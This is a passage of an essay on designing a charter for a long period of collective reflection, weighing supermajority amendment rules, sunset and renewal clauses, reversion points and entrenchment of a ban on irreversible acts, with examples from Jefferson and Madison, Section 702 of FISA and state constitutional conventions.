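Current voting patterns give some reason for optimism that an assembly could avoid cycles without a very high threshold. In *Ideology and existence of 50%-majority equilibria in multidimensional spatial voting models*, Crès and Ünver (2005) ask why constitutions and corporate charters rarely require more than about 70%, even though elections involve dozens of issues. They answer partly that ideology bundles issues together, citing research that found two dimensions explain more than 80% of the variation in votes in all but one United States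 Congress. In their own model, random bundling of very many issues almost surely makes the mean voter's position stable even under simple majority. But a long reflection is meant to encourage people to judge each question on its merits. If it succeeded, issues would be less bundled, and the assembly would need a higher threshold to avoid cycles than today's legislatures do.

### Smaller changes

Lawyers have long known that a higher threshold makes amendments rarer. The legal scholar Michael Gilbert (2017), in *Entrenchment, Incrementalism, and Constitutional Collapse*, shows that a higher threshold also makes the amendments that pass smaller. In his example, three legislators want tax rates of 2%, 10% and 20%, and the current rate is 1%. Under majority rule, the second and third can raise it to 10%. Under unanimity they also need the first legislator, who is nearly satisfied with the current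 rate and will refuse any rate of 3% or more.

The same happens in the example charter. Suppose it lets people use 20% of the solar system's resources during the reflection. Of the 100 members, member 1 thinks the ideal figure is 1%, member 2 thinks it is 2%, and so on up to 100%. Each votes for the option closer to their ideal, so a proposal to raise the figure wins the votes of everyone whose ideal is above the midpoint between 20% and the proposed figure. Under a 51-vote rule, the proposers need members 50 to 100. Member 50 will accept any increase to less than 80%, because 80% is as far above her ideal as 20% is below it. Under a 67-vote rule, they also need members 34 to 49, and member 34 will refuse 48% or more.

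| Votes required | Largest possible rise from 20 | Figures that no vote can change |
|---|---|---|
| 51 | to just under 80 | 50 to 51 |
| 67 | to just under 48 | 34 to 67 |
| 75 | to just under 32 | 26 to 75 |
| 81 | none | 20 to 81 |

At 75 votes, the assembly can raise the figure to 31 but no further, although half its members want more than 50. The last column also shows how much power the founders have. Under a 67-vote rule, a founding figure of 35 would survive, and so would one of 65, so a special interest has a great deal to gain from helping to write the original rules. The range of figures that survive is narrower when members think alike. Gilbert suggests this may help explain why Alabama amended its constitution about eight times a year while Japan, with nearly the same amendment rule, had not amended its own once by 2017.

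A 67-vote rule seems to do little damage in this example, since 47 is close to the middle, but that is because the old figure was so far out of line. Had it been 33, just outside the protected range, the largest possible rise would have been to just under 35. Gilbert worries about opinion that drifts slowly in one direction. If every member's ideal rises by one point a year, a figure that starts at 34 is raised by a point or so every year from the next year on, and still trails the middle member's ideal by about 16 points. Gilbert calls this entrenchment failure, because members get neither stability nor a rule that most of them like.

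Waiting longer between amendments would not close the gap. If the members let the figure fall as far behind as 20 is in the table, then raised it as far as they could, to within a few points of the middle, they would need only one amendment every 27 years or so. But the figure would still trail the middle by about 17 points on average. Under steady drift, it fluctuates around the ideal of member 34, no matter when the assembly votes.

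This matters more for a long reflection than for an ordinary state, because a successful reflection should produce that kind of drift. If its members are really learning, their opinions should move mostly in one direction, as opinion about slavery eventually did. They would then spend most of the period under rules that suit the slowest learners among them.

Some evidence suggests that the effect occurs in practice. Gilbert and a co-author found 37 cases in which American voters faced two conflicting ballot proposals, one closer to existing law than the other. The closer one won more votes in 24 of them, and coin flips would produce at least that many wins about one time in twenty. He also cites the Fifteenth Amendment, which forbade racial discrimination in voting. One draft that passed the Senate also protected the right to hold office, but Congress dropped that protection before sending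 the amendment to the states. He concedes that a clean test is impossible because it would require the results of votes that legislatures never hold.

His analysis is also a reply to the claim that amendment can keep a constitution up to date, since members may well amend an outdated rule and still leave it outdated. A court can make larger jumps, because judges decide by simple majority. But in the example charter, the largest corrections would then be made by the body that a faction with 51 seats would most like to fill. The threshold also strengthens the court because the assembly needs 67 votes to overrule the court's reading of the charter.

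A threshold can also become stricter without anyone voting to raise it. Dixon and Holden (2009) show in *Amending the Constitution* that the supermajorities required to amend the United States Constitution have become harder to reach as the voting bodies have grown. Suppose each member of an assembly independently has a 60% chance of favouring an amendment. A two-thirds majority forms about 40% of the time among 15 members, 9% of the time among 100, and practically never among ten billion. An assembly that kept admitting new members would gradually lose the power to amend its charter unless the founders lowered the percentage as the membership grew.

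### Tiers, second votes and delays

Founders can combine the threshold with other tools, and the simplest is to use several thresholds. Buchanan and Tullock think it obvious that different kinds of decision call for different rules. In their view, a society with a single rule for everything has no constitution in the normal sense. *Choosing How to Choose* (Barbera and Jackson, 2000) similarly defines a constitution as one voting rule for ordinary business and possibly another for amendments. Members might vote to replace the amendment threshold itself, so it needs its own safeguards. *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (Ghoroghi, 2026) proposes sorting the rules that bind AI agents running buildings into tiers, some harder to amend than others. Ghoroghi observes that existing frameworks can express such tiers but offer no theory of which rule belongs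 in which.

The two cost curves help explain which rules should be harder to change, since they imply higher thresholds for decisions that could do more harm. The charter might require 51 votes to change the assembly's timetable, 67 to change how it appoints judges and 76 to weaken the ban on irreversible acts. The thresholds could also differ by direction, so that 51 members could add an act to the banned list but removing one would take 76. However, a high threshold protects a rule only if there is no easier way around it. If an ordinary law defines "irreversible act", 51 members can make the ban meaningless by rewriting the definition, so the definition needs the same threshold as the ban.

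Another tool is to require two votes with an election in between. Delaware's legislature has to pass a constitutional amendment by a supermajority and then pass it again after the next election, and Nevada's voters have to approve a citizens' amendment at two elections in a row. Gilbert models a double vote as two bodies that both have to agree, so a rule can't change if it lies between the positions of their median members. The second vote adds no obstacle when opinion stays the same, but it blocks a change whose first majority was a fluke.

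A supermajority rule treats a small majority that lasts for decades the same as a brief one. If 55 of 100 members steadily support a reform for 30 years, they never get it under a 67-vote rule, but they get it on the second vote if the charter requires 51 votes twice, with an election in between. How well the second vote protects against capture depends on who runs that election. Suppose a faction has a one-in-five chance of winning 51 seats at any election. If the elections are independent, its chance of winning two in a row is one in 25. If it can use its office to redraw districts or silence critics, and this raises its chance of winning the second election to 60%, its chance of winning both is about one in eight.

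The third tool is to let an amendment pass now but take effect much later. The Twenty-seventh Amendment to the United States Constitution uses a mild form of this by delaying any change in congressional pay until after the next House election. A longer delay restores the veil of uncertainty. In the example of the five blocs, each winner gains 10 and each loser loses 25 if the ban is lifted. Even a bloc with ships will vote to lift the ban only if it is more than 71% sure of being among the winners when the amendment takes effect, since 0.71 × 10 roughly equals 0.29 × 25.

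Suppose there is a 10% chance each year that events will reshuffle the coalitions at random. The chance that a bloc now in the lead will be among the winners after *t* years is then 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.9^*t*, which falls below about 71% in year 12. A 12-year delay would therefore lead even the blocs with the ships to vote to keep the ban, without any supermajority requirement. The argument fails if the leading blocs expect to stay ahead, as MacAskill's escape velocity implies for a faction that has begun to secure itself. It also fails for members who want to settle the stars out of conviction, since they will still want to in 12 years.

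### What a supermajority protects

The American constitutional lawyers John McGinnis and Michael Rappaport defend supermajorities in *Originalism and the Good Constitution* (2013), which Bloom and Tebbe review. They argue that a simple majority makes law unstable, whereas a supermajority requires broad consensus and keeps passing majorities from harming minorities. They also appeal to a loose version of the veil of ignorance, and they use Condorcet's jury theorem to argue that a rule with the support of a very large group is probably a good one.

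Bloom and Tebbe doubt that the jury theorem carries over from juries to constitutions, where there may be more than two options and no plainly correct one. Even where it does apply, it supports large groups rather than high thresholds. If each of the charter's 100 members is again right 55% of the time, independently of the others, a 51-vote rule lets through 82% of good amendments and 13% of bad ones. A 67-vote rule lets through about 1% of good amendments and fewer than one in 100,000 bad ones. So an amendment that wins 67 votes is very probably good, but one that falls short is almost as likely to be good as it was before the vote.

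Like any slow amendment rule, this one suits a long reflection better than a short one. Suppose the assembly voted on the same amendment every year and its members judged it afresh each time. Over a thousand years, a good amendment would almost certainly pass, while a bad one would have less than a 1% chance. Over ten years, the good one would have a 9% chance. Real members mostly keep their opinions from one year to the next, so a good amendment would be less likely to pass than these figures imply.

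The political theorist Melissa Schwartzberg, in *Counting the Many* (2014), objects that supermajority rules privilege the status quo and give a minority a veto. The mathematician Kenneth May had proved in 1952 that majority rule is the only way of choosing between two options that treats all voters alike, treats both options alike and always responds when a voter changes her mind in an option's favour. A 67-vote rule treats voters alike but not the two options, because changing the existing rule takes 16 more votes than a simple majority. The veto benefits whichever minority prefers the existing rule. In the example charter, this could be the 34 members who profit from an unjust exclusion, while the excluded and their 60 allies get no protection. McGinnis and Rappaport's argument about protecting minorities holds only if the starting rules are already fair to them.

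A better argument for some kind of veto is that a vote does not measure how much people care. Kwiek (2012), in *Repeated Voting with Complete Information*, models a committee that keeps voting until one of two options reaches the required majority, where each further round leaves the members worse off. Raising the requirement moves power from the middle voter to more extreme ones. But Kwiek also finds that simple majority falls short because it ignores the strength of people's opinions. Members who stand to lose everything will hold out longer than members with a mild preference. Holding out is a crude measure, however, since fanatics and very rich people can also hold out for a long time.

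Votes can also be bought, whatever the threshold. Gilbert assumes bargaining between members is expensive. If it were free, the people who gained from an amendment could pay enough opponents to reach any threshold, provided their gains exceeded the losses of everyone else with a vote. A faction with 51 seats needs to buy 16 votes to reach a threshold of 67, and the right to settle a galaxy might be worth many times their price. Raising the threshold to 76 means the faction must buy 25. That makes bribery more expensive and harder to hide but doesn't prevent it, so a ban on paying for votes probably matters as much as the threshold.

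Schwartzberg's objection is strongest when a mistake can be undone, because a majority that errs can then correct itself and a veto only preserves the founders' errors. For most of the charter's rules, requiring 51 votes both before and after an election would guard against panics without giving 34 members a permanent veto. The objection is much weaker for the ban on irreversible acts, because a majority that lifted the ban could not undo the acts that followed. Wrongful exclusion is a strong reason to make the membership rule easy to amend, but admission is close to irreversible, because new members can vote against their own removal and for the admission of others like them. One compromise would be to let 51 members admit a new group in two votes separated by an election, with the newcomers taking no part in that election or the second vote.

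## The case for rules that expire

Even if an amendment needs few votes, somebody has to propose it, find time for it on the agenda and win over members who are used to the old rule. A sunset clause shifts that work to the rule's supporters, who have to gather the votes to keep it when its term runs out.

### Jefferson's nineteen years

In *Letter from Thomas Jefferson to James Madison*, written in France in September 1789, Jefferson asked whether one generation has a right to bind another. He thought it self-evident that the earth belongs "in usufruct to the living", meaning that they may use it and enjoy what it produces but do not own it. He argued that when a man dies, his land goes back to society, and his heirs or creditors receive it only because society's laws give it to them. A man therefore has no natural right to burden the land beyond his own lifetime. If he did, he could spend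 the income of several generations in advance. Jefferson thought the same limit applied to a whole society, because its rights are only the sum of its members' rights.

To work out how long a society can bind itself, Thomas Jefferson imagined a generation whose members are all born on one day, come of age together at 21 and die together 34 years later. At 21 they could take on a debt for 34 years, at 22 for 33 years, and at 54 for one year. Real generations overlap, so he needed a term that would be the same whenever it began. He chose the time it takes for a majority of the adults alive at the start to die.

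Jefferson calculated the figure of 19 years from a table by the French naturalist Buffon, which gives the ages of 23,994 people at death. In a society with 23,994 births a year and the same pattern of deaths, 10,675 people turn 21 each year, and the adult population stays at 348,417. Half of the adults alive on any given day will be dead 18 years and eight months later, which Jefferson rounded up.

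He applied the limit first to public debt, and suggested that France's new constitution should forbid the nation to borrow more than it could repay in 19 years. He then extended it to all laws and constitutions. Enforcing any of them for longer, he wrote, is "an act of force and not of right".

Jefferson expected the reply that people who can repeal a law are as free as people whose laws expire. He thought this would be true only if a majority could always get its way fairly and without obstruction. In practice the people cannot all assemble, their representation is unequal, factions and bribery corrupt their councils, and every proposal has to pass checks. When a law expires, these obstacles work against the people who want to keep it.

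The figure of 19 years depends on how long people live. If everyone lived to exactly 80, and the same number turned 21 each year, half of the adults alive when a law passed would be dead 29 and a half years later. If nobody died, the majority that passed a law would never die out, so by Jefferson's reasoning the law would never expire. This is a serious gap in his argument when it is applied to a long reflection. In his Forethought essay on path-dependence, MacAskill observes that death has always limited how long any group can hold power, and that advanced technology may remove the limit, since digital minds do not age and medicine might stop human ageing.

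Founders could repair Jefferson's rule by letting a law expire once the members who joined after it passed outnumber those who were members at the time. If no one dies and membership grows by 1% a year, this takes about 70 years. But a faction that could create new members would control when laws expire.

### Madison's reply

Madison replied in February 1790, in *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson*. He called the idea "a great one" but doubted that it would work. He divided a society's acts into constitutions, ordinary laws, and laws containing commitments that the legislature cannot revoke, such as public debts, and he had different objections for each.

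James Madison thought that a constitution people revised often would lose the respect that comes with age, which may help even the most rational government. He also thought periodic revision might create harmful factions. And if a government ended on a fixed date unless the people acted, they might fail to act in time and be left without one.

On debts, Madison answered Jefferson's premise. He argued that nature gives the living only the earth in its natural state, and that people who enjoy the improvements made by the dead owe something in return. Some debts also pay for things that benefit later generations, such as the defeat of an invader, and may take more than 19 years to repay. Madison proposed instead that the living should not inherit more in burdens than in benefits.

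Madison's objections to expiry for ordinary laws were practical. If legislators did not renew the laws in time, most property rights would vanish, and people who wanted to restore them would fight those who wanted to redistribute the property. Even before then, the approaching expiry date would lower property values, discourage steady work and favour the shrewd. He also turned Jefferson's best argument, that laws are hard to repeal, against expiry. The same obstacles make laws hard to renew, so a society that uses expiry to escape oppression may end up with anarchy.

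He saw no alternative to tacit assent, which means treating people as agreeing to established laws if they do not object. He thought majority rule itself depends on it, because nature gives a majority no authority over a minority. The members of a society must therefore have agreed unanimously at some point to accept majority decisions, and people born later never expressly consented to that agreement.

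Madison's fear of a gap between governments applies more strongly to a long reflection, because a group with ships ready could act during even a short gap in the ban on irreversible acts. His concern for property applies less strongly. Nobody should be building up permanent claims to the stars during a reflection, so it may help if such claims lose value as each renewal approaches. His argument from tacit assent is weakest of all for beings that the membership rule excludes, since they cannot vote against the rule and nobody can treat their silence as agreement.

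Tremmel, in the Intergenerational Justice Review, looks for a middle course between a constitution that lapses on a set date and one that stays in force unless enough people object. He notes that no country today has a constitution that lapses on a set date. He would keep constitutions in force by default but add commissions that meet at fixed intervals to propose reforms. In the example charter, such a commission would put neglected questions on the agenda, but it would not help the 60 members who want to repeal an unjust exclusion, because they would still need 67 votes.

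### Reauthorization clauses

In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*, MacAskill revives Jefferson's proposal under the name "explicitly temporary commitments". He argues that AGI could enforce an agreement indefinitely, so a hasty bargain might never end. He wants every major new law or institution to include a reauthorization clause, or sunset clause, with a term of perhaps 20 years.

Jefferson based his case for expiring rules on the rights of the living, so his argument depends on people dying. MacAskill bases his on ignorance, so it also applies to people who live forever and are bound only by their own earlier decisions. He finds the argument most persuasive for questions that nobody is yet wise enough to settle, such as what rights AIs should have and how people should use resources in space. The founders of a long reflection would not yet be wise enough to settle almost any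 question.

MacAskill suggests that an expiry clause could measure either calendar time or "subjective" time, for instance by ending a law after a certain amount of computation. The choice matters once some members think faster than others. A mind running 1,000 times faster than a human brain would live through 20,000 subjective years before a 20-year clause came due. If the clause instead counted 20 of that mind's subjective years, it would come due about once a week, and human members would do little except vote on renewals.

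A computation clock also speeds up as computers multiply. Suppose the founders set the limit at 20 units, where one unit is the computation that members use in the first year. At a constant rate, the clause comes due after 20 years. If usage doubles every year, members use 1, 2, 4 and 8 units in the first four years and reach the limit about a third of the way through the fifth. The earlier date would be sensible if members spent the extra computation on deliberation, but factories and games use computation too. A faction that owned many computers could also run them harder to bring the date forward when it had the votes, or idle them to delay it.

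One compromise is for a rule to expire at a calendar date or a computation limit, whichever comes first, but never within a year of its last renewal. The one-year minimum would spare human members from constant voting, though a fast mind could still live for 1,000 subjective years under a rule it had no chance to reconsider. The calendar date also has to suit the length of the reflection. If superintelligence finished the work in ten years, a rule set to expire after 20 would never come up for renewal.

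### How expiry moves the veto

Under the example charter's amendment rule, 34 members can keep any rule in place. If the charter instead expired unless 67 members voted to renew it, 34 members could end it. If renewal needed only 51 votes, ending it would take 50 members.

| Arrangement | Members needed to keep a rule | Members needed to end it |
|---|---|---|
| Rule endures, amendment needs 67 votes | 34 | 67 |
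| Rule expires, renewal needs 51 votes | 51 | 50 |
| Rule expires, renewal needs 67 votes | 67 | 34 |
| Rule expires, renewal needs 34 votes | 34 | 67 |

A supermajority requirement that protects a rule from amendment puts it at risk when it comes up for renewal. Even a simple majority requirement for renewal helps the 60 members who want to repeal the exclusion, because its 40 supporters cannot find 51 votes to renew it. If renewal takes only 34 votes, 34 supporters can keep a rule, just as they can under the ordinary amendment rule. The only difference is that they have to vote for it, so a rule that nobody cares about any more expires.

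Expiry removes bad rules quickly, but over time it is likely to remove good ones too. If each of the 100 members is again right 55% of the time and renewal needs 51 votes, a bad rule has less than a 2% chance of surviving two renewals. But a good rule has only about a 13% chance of surviving ten in a row if the members judge it afresh each time. Losing a good rule would usually be a nuisance, since the assembly could pass it again the following year. But if the ban on irreversible acts lapsed even once, that might be enough to end the reflection.

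Expiry also helps with the slow drift of opinion that Gilbert analysed. When opinion drifted a point a year, the 67-vote rule left the figure for resource use about 16 points behind the middle member's ideal. If the figure expired every 20 years and the members then reset it to that ideal by simple majority, it would trail by 20 points at the end of each term but by only 10 on average.

### The reversion point

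The reversion point is what happens if the members fail to renew a rule. It can matter more than the number of votes needed for renewal, because it gives bargaining power to whoever fears a lapse least.

Suppose renewing the charter takes 67 votes, and the assembly consists of a bloc of 66 members and a bloc of 34 who own ships. Renewal is worth 100 in total, which the blocs can divide through the terms of the new charter. If the charter lapses, the shipowners can launch, so they get 40 and the majority gets 10. Renewal therefore adds 50, and if the blocs split that gain equally, the shipowners end up with 65 and the majority with 35. Now suppose the ban on launching stays in force after a lapse, and each bloc gets 20. Renewal then adds 60, and an equal split leaves each bloc with 50. The shipowners lose their advantage even though the voting rule is the same.

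A reversion point that everyone dreads also gives power to whoever writes the renewal proposal. Suppose the members' ideal figures for resource use run from 1% to 100%, and a committee makes a single proposal that needs 51 votes and that nobody may amend. If a lapse bans all resource use, the committee can get any figure from 1% to 99%, because at least 51 members prefer each of these to nothing. If a lapse sets the figure at 40%, a committee that wants more can get at most 59%. Letting other members amend the proposal would bring the result towards the middle.

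The founders could choose among several reversion points:

| If the members do not renew the charter | Who fears a lapse least | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| All rules end | Groups that are ready to launch | A single lapse may be irreversible |
| The old rules continue indefinitely | People who like the old rules | The vote changes nothing |
| The old rules continue for a year, then end | Opponents of the rules at first, then groups ready to launch | The crisis comes a year later |
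| The ban stays, but the assembly can do nothing else | People content to wait | A few members can halt the reflection |
| The ban stays, and voters elect a new assembly | Members who expect to win their seats back | A fight over who runs the election |

The last option looks best for a long reflection. It addresses Madison's worry about a gap between governments, and the sitting members, who can end a deadlock, have the most to lose from one. But a faction confident of winning the election might cause a deadlock on purpose.

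### What has happened to temporary rules

MacAskill's example of success is Intelsat, the multilateral project that built the first global network of communications satellites. Its members set it up under interim agreements in 1964 and began negotiating definitive agreements in 1969, which came into force in 1973. MacAskill thinks the temporary terms helped persuade countries other than the United States to join. The interim agreements stayed in force during the talks, so nobody could threaten to cut off the service. This is encouraging, but it is one case, chosen by a supporter of the idea, and the partners all wanted the satellites. South Africa's interim constitution of the 1990s applied the same technique to a whole state.

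American surveillance law has a longer and more mixed record with expiry dates. The USA PATRIOT Act, which Congress passed in 2001 after the September 11 attacks, included 16 surveillance powers due to expire at the end of 2005. In 2006 Congress made 14 of them permanent. The remaining powers lapsed briefly in June 2015. Critics used that expiry date to press for limits, and the law that restored the powers also ended the government's bulk collection of telephone records. The powers lapsed again in March 2020.

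Another surveillance law, Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, lapsed in 2026. It lets American agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without a warrant, including their messages with Americans. Critics want agencies to get a warrant before they search the data for Americans' messages. Shutt reports in *A US spying law expires amid distrust of Trump moves* that Congress had met every renewal deadline since passing the law in 2008.

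The latest deadline was 20 April 2026. Congress failed to agree on a longer renewal, including a Republican plan for five years, and extended the law by ten days, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Congress Extends Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act Deadline* (2026). A second extension kept the law in force until June. On 11 June the House rejected another short extension by 198 votes to 218, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance*, and the law lapsed on 12 June.

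Warrants had dominated the debate for months, but the final breakdown was over an appointment. President Trump had chosen Bill Pulte, the head of the federal housing finance regulator, as acting director of national intelligence, and Democrats refused to extend the law with him in that post. Trump later said he would oppose renewal unless Congress also passed his elections bill. Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?* adds that the House had passed a bill in April that would renew the law until 2029 and bar the central bank from issuing a digital currency. The Senate voted 47 to 52 against taking it up. The expiry date gave all of them leverage, and several used it on matters that had little to do with surveillance.

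The lapse changed very little. A special court authorises the collection each year, and the law allows collection to continue until that authorisation runs out, even if the law itself has lapsed (McDaniel, 2026, *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday*). The current authorisation lasts until 17 March 2027, so letting the law lapse meant nine more months of almost the same programme. Some lawmakers feared that companies would stop cooperating and go to court, but Jay Clayton, who became director of national intelligence in July, testified in November that the number of communications collected had not fallen substantially. Democrats could refuse to renew the law with little consequence. CBS News' *A key spy authority, Section 702, is expiring due to inaction* reports the Democratic senator Dick Durbin's assurance that it would not really lapse.

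Congress had not decided by 18 November whether to restore the law through the annual defence bill, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). Reform groups oppose this because it would deny them a separate vote on warrants. Senator Ron Wyden, who has long campaigned for a warrant requirement, told Sledge (*Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, 2026) that he had never felt so close to real reform. The sunset had strengthened the reformers' position but had not yet won them a warrant rule.

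A renewal vote also depends on what the voters know. In October, Wyden and another Democratic senator, Adam Schiff, accused the administration of hiding a court opinion on the programme that they said documented "serious abuses". The law required the government to publish the opinion or a summary by 13 September. If the charter's founders want members to judge a power on its record, they should forbid renewing it until the officials who use it have published that record.

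Section 33 of Canada's Charter of Rights and Freedoms lets a legislature override certain rights, but each override ends after five years unless the legislature passes it again. No Canadian legislature may sit for more than five years, so voters always get an election before a renewal. Quebec used the clause in 2019 to protect a law that bars some public employees from wearing religious symbols, and renewed the override in 2024 after the governing party won another election. The limit forced the majority to face the voters and then vote for the override again, but it did not protect the minority from a majority that stayed in power.

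Several American states ask voters at fixed intervals whether to call a convention to rewrite the state constitution. If they vote no, the old constitution stays in force, so this is closer to Tremmel's endurance by default than to Jefferson's expiry. Michigan asks every 16 years. WKAR's *Michigan voters reject constitutional convention, approve campaign finance restrictions* (2026) reports that voters said no on 3 November 2026, as they had in 1978, 1994 and 2010. An early count, with 16% of votes in, had 75.6% against. New York asks every 20 years, and its voters rejected a convention in 2017 by more than four to one.

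The campaign against a convention suggests that fear of losing particular clauses, rather than satisfaction with the constitution, may explain why Michigan's voters have refused one four times in a row. House (2026), in *Michigan elections*, describes a coalition of labour, business and advocacy groups that spent nearly $3 million opposing the convention. They warned that it would waste money and let special interests rewrite everything, including the protection for abortion that voters had added in 2022. A convention puts every clause at risk at once, so everyone who values any one clause has a reason to oppose it. On the same day, voters overwhelmingly approved new limits on campaign contributions, so they were willing to change the law when they could see exactly what the change was.

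Founders could avoid this problem by letting clauses expire one at a time, for example one of 20 clauses each year. Suppose a faction has a one-in-five chance of controlling each renewal. If all 20 clauses come up together, it has a 20% chance of rewriting everything. With separate renewals, it will almost certainly control at least one, but it can expect to rewrite only four clauses. Staggering therefore makes total capture much less likely, unless one of the clauses the faction rewrites controls the others, as the rules on elections and amendments would. Those rules need more protection than staggered expiry.

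### Resisting lock-in escape velocity

The hardest test for an expiry rule is MacAskill's "lock-in escape velocity", in which leaders use each secure term to win another twice as long. If the first term is ten years, ten terms add up to 10,230 years, which is longer than the whole reflection he imagined in 2018.

If rulers have a 90% chance of keeping power each term, their chance of lasting ten terms is 35%, and they will eventually fall if those odds never improve. But if they use each term to halve the risk of losing power in the next, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, they have an 81% chance of never losing it. They can therefore rule permanently without ever being invulnerable, if they reduce the risk fast enough.

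MacAskill suggests that a government facing new biological weapons might build mass surveillance to prevent an attack, which would also help it stay in power. He also suggests that leaders who did not age could design new citizens who would sincerely vote to keep them. He imagines a world that commits itself only to some minimal moral norms, which then lead to much more thorough lock-in. The point of no return, he adds, could come well before anyone has the technology for permanent control.

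Suppose the charter requires the leaders to win renewal every ten years, on terms they cannot improve. They would need 1,000 renewals in 10,000 years, and even with a 99% chance each time, they would have only a 0.004% chance of winning them all. Expiry can therefore prevent escape velocity, but only if the leaders can neither lengthen their terms nor raise their odds. A clause that only requires renewal every ten years does not stop them from doing either.

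The charter should say that no renewal may last longer than the original term or remove the expiry date. Congress removed the expiry date from most of the PATRIOT Act powers that had one. The charter should also count a new office with the same powers as a renewal of the old one, because otherwise leaders could let their office lapse and move into the new one.

It is harder to keep officials' odds of renewal from improving over time. Officials whose powers are up for renewal should not run the vote or decide who may take part in it. Members created since the last renewal should not take part in the next one, so that leaders cannot manufacture a majority, although this would be unfair to newcomers who were not designed to be loyal. The powers that do most to keep people in office, such as surveillance and command of armed forces, should have the shortest terms. When these powers lapse, their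 equipment has to be removed along with their legal authority. If a surveillance power lapses but its sensors, staff and data remain, the next government will be tempted to switch the system back on.

The ban on irreversible acts should not expire in this way, because the same arithmetic applies to it. If the ban needed renewal every ten years, with a 99% chance of success each time, it would be as unlikely as the faction to last 10,000 years. The founders could let offices and powers lapse while the ban stays in force until members amend it.

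Leaders with enough force could ignore the date. A fixed date would still help their opponents act together, as Chatziathanasiou thinks a respected constitution does, because everyone can see when the date has passed. The Section 702 dispute suggests that a long winding-down period weakens this advantage. After the law lapsed, the collection was still legal, and senators argued about whether anything had changed. If a charter ended its officials' powers on the expiry date and handed them to a newly elected assembly, nobody who stayed on could claim to be acting under the old authority.

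## The case for fixing only what keeps the future open

An expiry date can suit an office but would be dangerous for the ban on irreversible acts, so the founders could sort the ground rules by what their successors would lose without them. They would entrench only the few rules that keep later choices possible and leave the rest to ordinary votes. They could aim for MacAskill's idea of viatopia, which concerns what a society needs while it is still working out where to go.

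### Viatopia

Viatopia means roughly "by way of this place". MacAskill compares it to high ground, which lost travellers should head for even if they do not know the way home, because they can see more from there. A good education helps a teenager who has no idea what career to choose for much the same reason.

MacAskill directs the comparison at utopians, who choose an ideal society and aim for it. He argues that members of every generation have been confident of their blueprints, and that their descendants have found them obviously wrong. He also rejects fixing the most urgent problem and then the next one, which the philosopher Karl Popper called "piecemeal engineering" and the futurist Kevin Kelly calls "protopianism". MacAskill sees a lot in its favour, but it gives no way to rank problems when many huge ones arrive together, as he expects them to during the transition to superintelligence.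 For example, someone who only fixes problems has no basis for choosing between speeding up AI to cure diseases sooner and slowing it down to gain time for better decisions.

One reader of the essay asked when the viatopian and the piecemeal reformer would act differently, since both want wealth, knowledge and safety. The example charter suggests a case. Suppose a company offers everyone on Earth cheap metal in return for permanent ownership of the asteroid belt. A piecemeal reformer would probably accept because poverty is urgent, while a viatopian would offer the company a lease instead of permanent ownership.

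MacAskill also defines a viatopia more precisely, as a society whose expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed "best feasible outcome". That outcome is one so good that an observer today would give only a one-in-10,000 chance to anything better. The probabilities are those a highly intelligent and well-informed observer would assign. An outcome is the whole history of a society, so people who think a dictator's benevolent takeover would spoil whatever came after it can count the takeover against the outcome.

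Let the best feasible outcome be worth 1 and extinction 0. A society with an even chance of either has an expected value of 0.5 and just qualifies. If a society has a 20% risk of a future worth −1, as bad as the best one is good, its other futures must average 0.875 for it to qualify. The definition does not mention openness, so a society locked into a future worth 0.6 qualifies, although it has no choices left and few people would call that future near-best. A society with every option open does not qualify if it has only a 40% chance of the best outcome and otherwise dies out. For MacAskill, then, keeping the future open is a means, and it is worth doing only if people are likely to use their options well.

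No member of the assembly would be the well-informed observer, so in practice they would depend on MacAskill's provisional list of conditions. Some of these would help a society whatever its aims: material abundance, scientific knowledge, very low catastrophic risk, and the ability to trade and to avoid war. The others help a society choose its direction. People should be able and motivated to reflect on their values, better arguments should win out over time, and decisions should help people get what they value. MacAskill also wants a wide variety of futures to remain possible, and wants the structures that secure all this to be hard to overturn.

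The last two conditions pull against each other, because a structure that nobody can easily overturn removes some futures from the list.

### Fixing some things to keep others open

Locking in some rules may help prevent a wider lock-in, because founders who entrenched nothing would not necessarily leave the future open. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think the world's values might stabilise without anyone planning it. This could happen if technology stopped producing surprises, people stopped dying, owners could easily give AI systems any goal, and no goal made a system better at gaining power than another. Such a world would end up with whatever values its most powerful members held at the time.

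Some rules protect many options by removing one. If the charter forbids the assembly from cancelling elections, the present majority loses that power, but every later majority can still replace the one before it. The founders could test each rule by asking what would happen if the assembly dropped it by mistake.

| Rule | If the assembly drops it by mistake | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| No launches to other stars | Nobody can recall the craft | Entrench |
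| Regular elections | The majority may never face voters again | Entrench |
| Open debate and public records | Members may never learn of their error | Entrench |
| Limit on the use of resources | Later members can restore it, but not what people used up | Ordinary vote, under an entrenched ceiling |
| Assembly timetable | Later members can restore it | Ordinary vote |
| Official doctrine of the good life | Later members can adopt it again | Leave out |

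The test works well in extreme cases, but it depends on whose options the founders count. A religious community that wants to leave the solar system and live by its own beliefs loses the option it values most. MacAskill mentions the philosopher Robert Nozick's "meta-utopia", in which communities pursue different visions. Members may leave, and no community may impose its vision on others. A charter could adopt both protections within the solar system, but it could not let the community take a star, because the first settlers might hold it permanently.

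Minimal rules can also preserve an unfair start. In the discussion of MacAskill's essay, the same reader suggested that competitive markets, with taxes on harmful side effects, might be all the viatopia anyone needs. Ord replied that economists have shown only that such markets reach an outcome where nobody can gain without someone else losing, which could be "a great outcome for one person but misery for 8 billion". Other theorems show that markets can reach a good outcome after a large enough transfer of wealth, but that outcome then depends mostly on the transfer. A charter that fixed only its procedures would have the same problem, because the people who entered the reflection with most of the wealth would still have it.

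Enforcement is a more serious difficulty. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman write that a dominant institution, to survive indefinitely, would need to watch everyone else closely enough to stop them from building weapons of mass destruction, building a rival of similar strength, or leaving its territory to settle empty space. The assembly would also have to prevent such weapons and departures, and a rival strong enough to ignore its ban would threaten the reflection. Its police would therefore look much like those of a regime that wanted the galaxy for itself, though the two institutions would differ in what could change their course.

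### Who decides which changes count

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe an institution that would change only through endorsed sources, such as votes or moral reflection. For example, certain people's decisions might be the only thing that could change its values. The assembly's founders would have to specify which people and which kinds of decision could do so.

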